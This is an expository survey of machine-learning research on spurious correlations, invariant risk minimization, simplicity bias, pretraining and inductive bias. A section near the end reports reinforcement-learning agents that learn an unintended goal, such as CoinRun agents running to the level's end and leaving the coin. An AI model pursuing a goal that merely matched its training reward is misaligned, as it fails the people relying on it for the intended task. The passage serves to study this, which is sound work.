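A second collection of photographs may help a developer separate an animal's shape from its background when one collection is not enough. Suppose 80 percent of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90 percent in another's, while a cow's outline is an equally reliable sign of a cow in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that the change between countries shows pasture to be a spurious feature. Developers usually shuffle their data before splitting them into training and test sets, and shuffling the two countries' pictures together destroys this evidence.

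### Relations that stay the same across environments

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) had already used the idea to look for causes. A model that predicts an outcome from its causes generally keeps working after an intervention on the predictors, whereas a model built on other correlations may fail badly. Their method collects every model whose accuracy holds across several experimental settings, and with high probability the causal model is among them. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a version for images, where single pixels are not meaningful causes and are far too numerous to test in every combination.

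They explain the principle with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1,\qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_2,\qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_3$$

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ have variance v, which differs between environments, and ε₃ always has variance 1. In any one environment, the best linear prediction from both inputs is

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{v+1}\,X_1 + \frac{v}{v+1}\,X_2$$

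X₂ gets a large weight because it is a noisy copy of Y, and its noise matters less when Y varies more, so the weight is 0.91 where v is 10 and 0.95 where v is 20. If a model uses X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both environments. Ordinary training on the pooled data puts about 0.94 on X₂, however many examples each environment supplies. If X₂ is later fixed at a million, the pooled model's predictions will be wrong by more than 900,000, but the rule that uses X₁ will work as before.

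Invariant risk minimization turns this comparison into a training objective. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which converts the input into features, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from them. With R_e for the risk in environment e, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ over all } \bar w \text{, for every } e$$

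A representation that passes on X₂ breaks the condition, because the best weights for its features differ between environments. One that passes on only X₁ satisfies it. So does a representation that passes on nothing, which is why the objective also asks for low risk. Searching for the best classifier inside the search for a representation is slow, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

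$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient measures whether scaling the model's output up or down would lower the risk in that environment. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the output would not lower the risk in any of them. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below five. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only the digit's shape cannot exceed 75 percent accuracy. They then coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test. Colour therefore predicted the training labels better than shape did, which makes this a structural conflict and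 not a tie. Ordinary training scored 87.4 percent on the training environments and 17.1 percent on the test, while invariant risk minimization scored 70.8 and 66.9 percent. Knowing which environment each training image came from was enough to reverse the preference for colour over shape.

That knowledge is often already available, because a hospital's name or a date usually accompanies each record. The method also assumes that the wanted relation is the one that stays constant across sources, so someone has to choose sources for which this is true. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset don't count as different environments, and that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. The method also can't separate two features that always occur together in every source. For example, if every bird in both countries is in a wood, the scenery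 is as stable as the bird's shape, and the method can't choose between them.

### How many environments invariance needs

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a relation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments if there are about d − r + d/r training environments and they differ enough. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps, so 20 inputs and 10 features give about 12 environments. In simulations with 20 inputs and only three environments, their method estimated the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training did. They could not prove a comparable result for nonlinear models.

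In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a linear model of classification with unlimited data from each environment, so that only the number of environments could limit the learner. They found that the invariant risk minimization objective selects the best invariant model if and only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, the learner can combine unstable features into one that looks stable.

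Suppose pasture and blue sky are both spurious signs of a cow. Their links to the label have strengths 3 and 1 in one country, and 1 and 3 in another. Neither sign is stable, but if they are equally noisy, their sum has a strength of 4 in both countries and passes the test. A model that uses both the sum and the cow's outline also has a lower risk than one that uses the outline alone, so training favors it. In a third country, where both links are reversed, the sum points to the wrong label. Adding data from that country would show that the sum is unstable, but adding a billion more photographs from the first two would not.

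The difficulty is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that does not use spurious features on inputs typical of the training environments but uses them everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows, so its score on the objective is almost the same as the intended model's. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the correlations there are reversed, it can be wrong on nearly every input. The construction proves that the objective permits such a model, but not that training would find it. Training environments that covered every possibility would rule it out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well.

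Experiments soon made the same comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight methods designed for multiple environments, on seven image datasets. They gave every method the same network, the same image alterations and the same number of attempts at tuning. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The results also depended on which data they used to choose each method's settings:

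| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits, ordinary training | Coloured digits, invariant risk minimization | All seven datasets, ordinary training | All seven datasets, invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

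On coloured digits, invariant risk minimization had a large advantage only when settings were chosen using data from the test environment. Such data gives information about the new conditions that a developer often lacks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that each method relies on an assumption about what stays constant, which nobody can test in advance. They attributed the strength of ordinary training partly to a larger network and stronger image alterations than earlier comparisons had used. This partly supports general-purpose improvements over specialised ones, though the networks of 2020 were small by current standards, and choosing alterations takes some knowledge of the task.

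### Constraints that depend on what causes what

Even when the nuisance is clearly identified, the right way to remove it depends on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show this in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* with two tasks that look alike because both predict a number from a review's text. Each task has a simple causal diagram.

One task is to predict how many readers will vote a product review helpful, without letting the prediction depend on whether the review is positive. In the causal graph, the writer's sentiment affects the text, and the text affects the votes, because readers vote after reading. The type of product affects both sentiment and votes, since buyers of books may write happier reviews and also vote more readily.

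The other task is to predict a film reviewer's star rating without being swayed by the film's genre. The arrow runs from the rating to the text, because reviewers write to explain their verdict. Another arrow runs from genre to the text. Genre and rating are also linked, since fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than fans of horror.

In both tasks, the developer wants a prediction that would not change if the nuisance were different. Nobody can observe the review that an unhappy customer would have written if happy, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that such a model's predictions must meet in observed data. For helpfulness, the predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. For star ratings, they must have the same distribution across genres only among films with the same rating.

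These constraints generally conflict. Suppose 70 percent of romantic comedies and 30 percent of horror films get good ratings. A model that predicts every rating perfectly satisfies the constraint for star ratings but violates the one for helpfulness, because its predictions differ between genres. Enforcing the helpfulness constraint here would cause mistakes. Applying the star-rating constraint to helpfulness is also harmful. Among product reviews with many votes, a negative one is less likely to have benefited from book buyers' generous voting, so it is probably better written. Forcing predictions to match within that group would hide a real difference in quality.

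Veitch and colleagues tested both constraints as training penalties on BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, product category affected the text, as rating does in the film example. Compared with using no penalty, the suitable penalty made the model less sensitive to swapped adjectives, while the one suited to helpfulness made it more sensitive. In another dataset, the label was whether two sentences contradict each other, and people had written the sentences to fit the label. The penalty suited to this dataset greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, and the other did not improve it.

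Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, generalised the result. They distinguished nuisances that are independent of the label, caused by it, linked to it through a common cause, or linked to it through data selection, and proved that no single constraint of this type is valid for all four. In an experiment with photographs of toys, the lighting depended on the kind of toy, and this link changed in the test. The constraint that matched how the data arose gave 85.4 percent accuracy, three others gave between 72.7 and 79.7 percent, and ordinary training gave 65.5 percent, so even a mismatched constraint can help. But when Kaur and colleagues increased the weight on a mismatched penalty, accuracy dropped below 40 percent.

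These methods require only modest knowledge. Kaur and colleagues need to know the type of link between each nuisance and the label, but not a full causal diagram. The type can be inferred from the data only under special conditions, so in general a person has to supply it. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) makes the similar point that knowledge of the task can sometimes rule out enough explanations to recover causal information that even unlimited examples lack.

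### What success under many changes implies

Much broader training might make such diagrams unnecessary if a model could work them out itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about what a successful model of this sort must have learned. The agent in the theorem observes part of a situation and makes one decision, whose value depends on the state of the world. Someone changes the world through a local intervention, such as fixing one variable or adding a constant to it, and tells the agent. The agent's regret is the value it loses compared with the best possible policy.

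If the agent has no regret under any mixture of such interventions, then for almost all tasks its decisions determine the full causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects the outcome. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate causal model whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a treatment is worth giving if the chance of disease exceeds 20 percent, and the agent is told that with probability q something has removed the disease, and that otherwise nothing has changed. If the original chance was p, it is now (1 − q)p. An agent that stops treating when q passes 0.5 must be acting as if p were 0.4. Repeating the questions for a world in which nobody smokes shows whether the switching point moves, and therefore whether smoking affects the disease.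 The proof requires only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a diagram, which need not be stored inside the agent in a recognisable form.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes, for any goal defined on the same variables. This favours very broad training, because training a system to succeed in many environments pushes it to learn how the world works, and that knowledge can be useful for tasks it wasn't trained on.

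However, the theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds and does not prove that broad training produces one. Richens and Everitt say that if the training data fit several causal models, an agent cannot learn the right one and so cannot adapt to every change. Data from interventions might solve this problem, but making the agent larger would not. The theorem also requires success under changes to every variable in the environment, and Richens and Everitt expect a narrower range of changes to yield only partial causal knowledge. It covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image, which excludes driving a car. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the theorem to decisions that do affect the environment.

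Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's utility function, which defines its goal, is known. Even a perfect causal model would not determine which label a particular user wants.

### Learning a bias from other tasks

A developer with a single collection of bird photographs may also have thousands of labelled collections made for other purposes. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) explains how a program could learn its inductive bias from these. With only one task, learning the bias is the same problem as solving the task, because the ideal bias would allow only the correct rule. Baxter therefore assumes a family of related tasks, from which both the training tasks and future tasks come at random. The learner looks for a set of rules that is small enough to learn from quickly but contains a good solution to each training task. Baxter proved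 that a set containing good solutions to enough training tasks will probably also contain good solutions to new tasks from the same family.

The theorem also gives the cost when the learned bias takes the form of features in a neural network. Let a measure the number of examples a task needs once the right features are known, and b the complexity of the possible feature sets. With n tasks, each needs a number of examples that grows as

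$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

and the number of tasks needed to find features that suit new tasks grows in proportion to b. If a were 100 and b were 10,000, and the constants in the bound were 1, a task learned alone would need 10,100 examples. With 100 tasks each would need 200, and with 10,000 tasks each would need 101. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters also worked, unchanged, for learning 2,600 others.

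Pretraining, in which a developer trains a model on broad data before adapting it to a particular job, works in much the same way. Baxter's proof does not cover current pretraining methods, but it shows why pretraining could help with ties. If 95 of every 100 earlier image tasks had labels for objects and five had labels for scenes, a learner could start a new, tied task at odds of 19 to 1 in favour of shape, without anyone having written a rule about objects and backgrounds. In theory, this is the strongest reply to the view that people must supply such knowledge by hand, because the missing preference comes from data. People did label the earlier tasks, or write the web captions used to train image-text models, but without the new task in mind.

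The reply depends on the new task resembling the earlier ones. If a user gives the same labels but means woodland and streets by them, the learned bias favors the wrong interpretation by 19 to 1. Across many new tasks from the same family, the learner would be right about 95 percent of the time. Collecting more tasks like the earlier ones would make its estimate of that percentage more precise without raising it.

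### How much variety is enough

Recent theorems quantify the variety of data needed within a single task. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many environments must supply data before a model works in nearly all others. Applied to hospitals, their assumptions are that some model in the family being considered has acceptable error at every hospital, and that the training hospitals are a random sample of those where the model might be used. They assume nothing about how the hospitals are related.

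A few hundred randomly sampled hospitals can be enough to detect models that fail at 5 percent of hospitals or more. For a model that fails at 5 percent, the chance that a random sample of 100 hospitals includes none where it fails is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If the developer chooses among a million models, a sample of 360 hospitals reduces the chance that any model with at least that failure rate looks acceptable at all of them to below 1 percent. This assumes enough patients at each hospital to measure each model's error rate there accurately. Once there are enough, adding patients from the same hospitals does not reduce the number of hospitals needed.

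For infinite families of models, Dwork and colleagues measure the size of the largest group of environments in which, for every possible subset, some model does well on that subset and badly on the rest. They call this size the domain shattering dimension, and proved that it determines the number of environments needed, up to logarithmic factors. It is at most of order d log(1/α). Here d is the VC dimension of the family, the measure of flexibility used in the domain adaptation bound, and α is the gap between the error the developer will accept and the lowest error that a single model can achieve in every environment. A learner can reach this guarantee by minimising its worst error across the sampled environments instead of its average error. An average error of 25 percent could mean no errors at three-quarters of hospitals and only errors at the rest.

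For a large neural network, d is enormous, so the general bound may require more hospitals than exist. The number actually needed can be far smaller if the hospitals are alike. Dwork and colleagues avoid the difficulty Rosenfeld and colleagues raised by requiring success in most environments from the same population, not in every conceivable one. Their guarantee would not cover a new type of hospital that the sampling could not have selected.

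*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) divides the risk in an environment outside the sampled population much as the domain adaptation bound does, but compares that environment with the most similar of several training environments. Reducing the difference in risk between the two requires either a training environment closer to the new one or a model whose rule changes less between them.

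An assumption about the rule can also replace some of this variety. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that data from one source can be enough if the true rule depends on only a few features and the learner considers only rules of that kind. The number of examples needed rises with k log n, where n is the number of features and k is the number the rule may use, so going from a thousand features to a million only doubles that term. But the training data must give enough weight to the combinations of features that are common in the new conditions, counting both the features the learned rule uses and those the true rule uses. If the labels follow shape but a model has learned scenery, for example, the training data would have to include birds on streets. Without them, the theorem gives no guarantee, and a preference for few features cannot decide between the two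 rules because each uses just one.

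## Experiments with ambiguity planted in the training data

A proof that two rules fit the same data equally well doesn't show which one a neural network will learn. To find out, researchers deliberately build a training set in which two or more rules give the correct label for every example, train a network on it, and then test the network on examples where the rules give different labels. With the bird photographs, they could paste birds onto woodland and cars onto streets for training, then paste birds onto streets for the test.

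Careful experimenters also check that the network can learn each rule separately, because if it cannot learn to recognise shapes, its use of scenery is not evidence of a preference.

These experiments can measure how a preference changes with network size or the amount of earlier training, but not how common ties are in data that nobody has arranged. The experimenters also decide which rule counts as intended, and they often pair an easy rule with a much harder one, which makes a strong preference more likely.

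### Collages with four ways to get the label

Teney and colleagues made each training image from four tiles, showing a handwritten digit, a digit from a house number, a garment and a vehicle. In one class the tiles showed two zeros, a pullover and a car, and in the other, two ones, a coat and a truck. Any one tile was enough to work out the label. In each of four test sets, only one tile matched the label and the other three were random.

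A network trained in the ordinary way scored 99.8 percent when the handwritten digit matched the label and about 50 percent, the same as guessing, on the other three test sets. It relied on only a few pixels of the handwritten digit.

To find the rules that ordinary training missed, Teney and colleagues trained several networks at once and penalised them for resembling each other. The penalty uses the input gradient ∇f(x), which records how much a network's output would change if each pixel of image x changed slightly. For networks f₁ and f₂, the penalty is

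$$\cos^2(\nabla f_1,\nabla f_2)=\frac{(\nabla f_1\cdot\nabla f_2)^2}{\|\nabla f_1\|^2\,\|\nabla f_2\|^2}$$

This is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), in which case small random changes to the image affect the two outputs independently.

The penalty did not work well alone, because an image has so many pixels that networks can satisfy the penalty by each relying on a different pixel or two. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which keeps each gradient close to the directions in which the images vary. They then trained each network a little further on the parts of the image that it relied on most. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best network on each test set.

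| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8 | 50.0 | about 50 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Orthogonal gradients only, 1,024 networks | 99.5 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 71.9 |
| Both penalties and further training, 8 networks | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 84.8 |
| Directly on the test conditions | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 85.5 |

Combining the best networks raised the average to 85.4 percent, almost as high as training on the test conditions did. So the training collages contained enough information to learn all four rules, and penalties that use no knowledge of digits or vehicles could get networks to learn them.

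However, Teney and colleagues gave the method extra information by using unlabelled collages to estimate how the images vary. These collages included the test sets, where the tiles appear in combinations missing from training. The 85 percent figure also depends on perfect selection, because it counts only the network that did best on each test set. The training labels provide no basis for choosing among the eight networks, so a developer would need labelled examples from the new conditions or would have to know which tile the task was about.

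### Choosing a model for an unfamiliar hospital

Teney and colleagues also applied their method to Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue that pathologists label as tumour or normal. The training and test images come from different hospitals. Nobody planted the ambiguity in this dataset, and earlier researchers had found that accuracy at new hospitals varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. Teney and colleagues took one of these trained networks and retrained only its final classifier.

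An ordinary classifier scored 68.4 percent at the test hospitals. With the orthogonality penalty, the best of about a dozen classifiers scored 74.6 percent, and the full method raised this to 82.5 percent. The network had therefore extracted useful features that its final layer did not use.

Again, the improvement depends on choosing the best classifier with labels from the test hospitals. Accuracy at the training hospitals did not predict which classifier would be best, and the best one for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. A small amount of labelled data would have been enough to choose well. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the test images, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on these almost perfectly tracked accuracy on the rest. Noisy Student, a general method that trains networks on guessed labels for unlabelled images, scored 86.7 percent in their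 comparison. It retrains whole networks, so the results are not directly comparable, but its score suggests that extra unlabelled data can help at least as much as searching for diverse classifiers.

### The preference for simple features

Handwritten zeros and ones look very different, whereas pullovers and coats look much alike, so it is not surprising that the network learned the digits. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how far this preference for simple features goes. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

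Shah and colleagues trained a network on data with 250 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature separated the classes with a single cutoff, while the other 249 needed several. To test which features the network relied on, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, breaking its link to the labels. Shuffling the single-cutoff feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 249 others had no effect. The same happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

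The network still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made the single-cut feature right only 95 percent of the time and gave the network several seven-band features that were always right, so the complex rule now fit the data better than the simple one. The network used only the single-cut feature anyway and scored about 95 percent on the test. Without that feature, it learned the banded ones perfectly. Tripling the network's width, adding a second layer and searching over training settings did not help. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help either, because all of them used the simple feature.

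Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that these datasets are artificial. Researchers had no general definition of a feature, so they used artificial datasets instead. Networks also do not always choose the geometrically simplest rule. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) added an extra channel to small colour photographs, alongside red, green and blue. A single cut through the values in this channel gave the label, whereas predicting it from the photographs required distinguishing five kinds of object from five others.

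A plain, fully connected network always used the extra channel. Two convolutional networks used it only if its pattern lay in a direction their architecture was sensitive to before training. Otherwise they used the photographs, which were harder and gave lower accuracy. What counts as simple therefore depends on the network, much as the length of a rule depends on the programming language it is written in. It may also depend on how much a feature stands out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), small image generators learned colour sooner if the colours contrasted strongly and size sooner if the sizes did.

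### How training suppresses the harder rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a simple feature can suppress a harder one. Each input in their model is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match. The third entry equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, so a network can do well by copying it. Under gradient descent, the usual training method, the network first learns to rely on the third entry, at an exponential rate. Once it fits most examples confidently, those examples produce little error to drive further learning, so the network learns the true rule only weakly.

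LaBonte and Muthukumar let d grow and assume that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d. At the end of training, the network is right on almost every example where the third entry equals the label and wrong on almost every example where it does not. This happens even with roughly as many examples as would be enough to learn the true rule if the third entry carried no information. There can still be many conflicting examples, so a learner using Bayes' rule could settle on the true rule from the same data. The theorem describes the network after a set number of training steps and does not rule out later improvement. They also give preliminary evidence that, for a fixed λ, the network eventually learns the true rule while retaining the spurious feature. More training may therefore work if the source has regular exceptions, even if it fails when exceptions are vanishingly rare.

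The order of examples also matters. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes networks trained to name four shapes, each usually shown with its own texture. With ordinary training, a small convolutional network named the correct shape in 5.6 percent of images where shape and texture conflicted. When training began with random textures, this rose to 81.2 percent, while accuracy on matching images hardly changed (from 89.4 to 87.7 percent). Degrading the early images while leaving their texture informative was less effective. Images with random textures are in effect conflicting examples, so this method also relies on supplied knowledge.

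### Larger networks and rare exceptions

When a spurious correlation in the training data has exceptions, a large network can memorise them and still rely on the correlation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested whether larger networks do this on two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network had to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. In Waterbirds, it had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with most waterbirds pictured against water and most landbirds against land. The researchers weighted the training examples so that every combination of label and correlated feature, such as blond men, counted equally. They then measured the error on the combination the network handled worst.

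On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent. Making it up to 96 times wider lowered the average error but raised the worst-group error above 60 percent. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for the best model large enough to fit every training example. The large models fitted the rare combinations perfectly in training, so there were no errors left for the heavier weight on those examples to correct. They had memorised the exceptions and applied the spurious rule to new images.

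In simulations, larger models did worse than smaller ones on the rare groups only if those groups were small enough and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the intended one. When all groups were equally common, the larger models did better on the worst group too. Balancing the groups by discarding examples from the common ones also worked, and a large model trained this way on under 5 percent of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

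This is direct evidence against the idea that a bigger network will resolve such conflicts by itself. When Sagawa and colleagues left out the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so the small networks succeeded only because someone had labelled the groups. These labels helped less as the networks grew. However, the networks were small by current standards, and those trained on CelebA saw no other data, so the experiments don't test what happens when a larger network also has much broader earlier training.

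### Pretraining on up to 30 billion words

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether broad earlier training can change a network's preference between tied rules. They used RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained twelve versions on text from Wikipedia and books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

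Each version then learned to sort sentences into two classes from ambiguous examples. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither. The model could learn either the grammatical rule about the verb or the surface rule about "the". Each test sentence had only one of the two features. Warstadt and colleagues paired four grammatical rules with five surface rules, such as whether the sentence was long or in title case, which gave 20 tasks. They scored each model from −1 (always followed the surface rule) to 1 (always followed the grammatical rule).

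In separate tests where only one rule fitted the training data, most of the models could learn either kind, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two of the grammatical rules poorly. When both kinds fitted, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface one. The models needed far more text to rely on grammatical features over surface features than to recognise them.

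Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the ambiguous training sentences with sentences whose labels fit the grammatical rule but not the surface rule. The table shows how many of these it took before the models generally began to follow the grammatical rule instead of the surface rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of conflicting sentences needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | change still incomplete at 1% |
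| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | change already under way at 0% |

The training sets had about 10,000 sentences, so 0.1 percent is ten sentences. On one of the harder pairs, irregular past verbs against title case, the model pretrained on 30 billion words switched to the grammatical rule after ten sentences in which the two features conflicted, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred.

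Nobody told the models that grammar mattered, and the sentences for each task stayed the same, so the preference must have come from pretraining, which in terms of Bayes' rule changed the starting odds. This contradicts a literal reading of the 2022 claim that such knowledge cannot emerge from scale, but not the narrower claim about more data from the same source, because Wikipedia articles and books are not further examples of the ambiguous task. Relying on pretraining can also take a lot of data. Going from 10 million to 30 billion words, a factor of 3,000, saved the developer at most about a hundred well-chosen sentences per task. But a developer can choose those sentences only after noticing the surface rule, and one pretrained model can serve many tasks.

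The final step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words, changed more than the amount of text. The published model's text also included news and web pages, the model was of the largest size tested, and there was only one such model, so its advantage could come from any of these differences. Thirty billion words is also little by current standards, and Warstadt and colleagues expected further pretraining to make the preference for grammar more consistent. Like any learned bias, that preference helps only with tasks that call for it.

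### Pretraining on photographs

Pretraining can also reverse a preference for a visual shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs. In the training data, 95 percent of the cats but only 5 percent of the dogs were dark, while in the test data colour was unrelated to the animal. A network that started from random values tended to count only dark cats as cats. The same network pretrained on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs, relied more on the animal itself. Lim and colleagues note that ImageNet already contains dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had learned the distinction from other labelled photographs.

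The same pretraining did not remove the shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA. The pretrained network recognised 93 percent of waterbirds against water but only 47 percent of those against land. It recognised blond hair in 83 percent of blond women but only 40 percent of blond men. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so earlier exposure to the subject isn't always enough to remove a shortcut. It may matter that ImageNet's labels distinguish species and breeds but don't group birds into waterbirds and landbirds.

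Changing the training objective can improve robustness more than pretraining on ImageNet. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares an ordinary classifier, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CelebA, with a generative classifier trained on CelebA alone. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like, then picks the class under which a new image is most probable. It therefore has to account for the whole image, while an ordinary classifier needs only enough information to separate the classes. Pretraining on 1.2 million extra labelled images improved the ordinary classifier but did not significantly close the gap in effective robustness. The researchers describe the comparison as preliminary. The generative approach is a general method with no special knowledge about hair or gender, so greater scale and task-specific knowledge are not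 the only options.

### Goals that agree during training

In reinforcement learning, different goals can earn the same reward in training. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran competently to the right-hand end and often left the coin behind.

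Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, systematically studied such preferences in small mazes. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. When that was the only object in the maze, an agent earned the same reward whether it had learned to pursue crosses, red things or any object. Of the 108 agents, some had one stage of training and others had a second stage with a different goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

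The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, and these scores predicted an agent's more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.7 percent of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour, in line with earlier findings about convolutional networks. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about any new features. For example, an agent trained on a blue cross and then a red cross would probably value crosses and give little weight to red.

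Reversing the two stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences, even though it encountered the same goals. The contents of the training data therefore do not fully determine how a network chooses between goals that fit the data equally well. Brown and Young studied sequences of training stages partly because developers train chat models in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the model's values. They also built a model with only a few variables that predicted agents' preferences from their training history, including kinds of history it had not been fitted to. If such predictions worked for larger systems, developers could anticipate which goal an agent would learn. So far the evidence comes from small agents in mazes eight squares wide.

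### Predicting orbits without learning Newton's law

Two rules can also fit the same data when one of them is a scientific explanation. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Either account can predict where a planet will go next, but only Newton's gives the force on it.

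Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits from many solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on the planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's mechanics, those examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces correctly. Its force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they found a nonsensical law that changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

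This kind of test is called an inductive bias probe because it examines how a model extends a small amount of new information. When the same test was applied to models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, the models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the pieces on the board were different.

Learning forces would have done little to help the transformer predict the orbit data. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on each other because it is tiny, so every simulated planet followed an exact ellipse. Real planets depart slightly from their ellipses, which Newton's law explains and Kepler's rule does not. More simulated orbits of the same kind would not have distinguished Newton's law from Kepler's rule. The transformer's failure is therefore stronger evidence about this training data than about what a transformer could learn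 from richer observations.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for changes that would lead a transformer to Newton's account. The original transformer had learned from 20 billion tokens, with each coordinate of a position rounded to one of 7,000 bins. It started with no information about which bins were neighbours and never learned an accurate map of them. In a simplified version of the task, with a single oscillating coordinate, more data improved this map, but the gains slowed markedly as the data approached 100 million tokens. Making the internal vectors longer hardly improved the map, while reducing the number of bins to 128 improved it dramatically.

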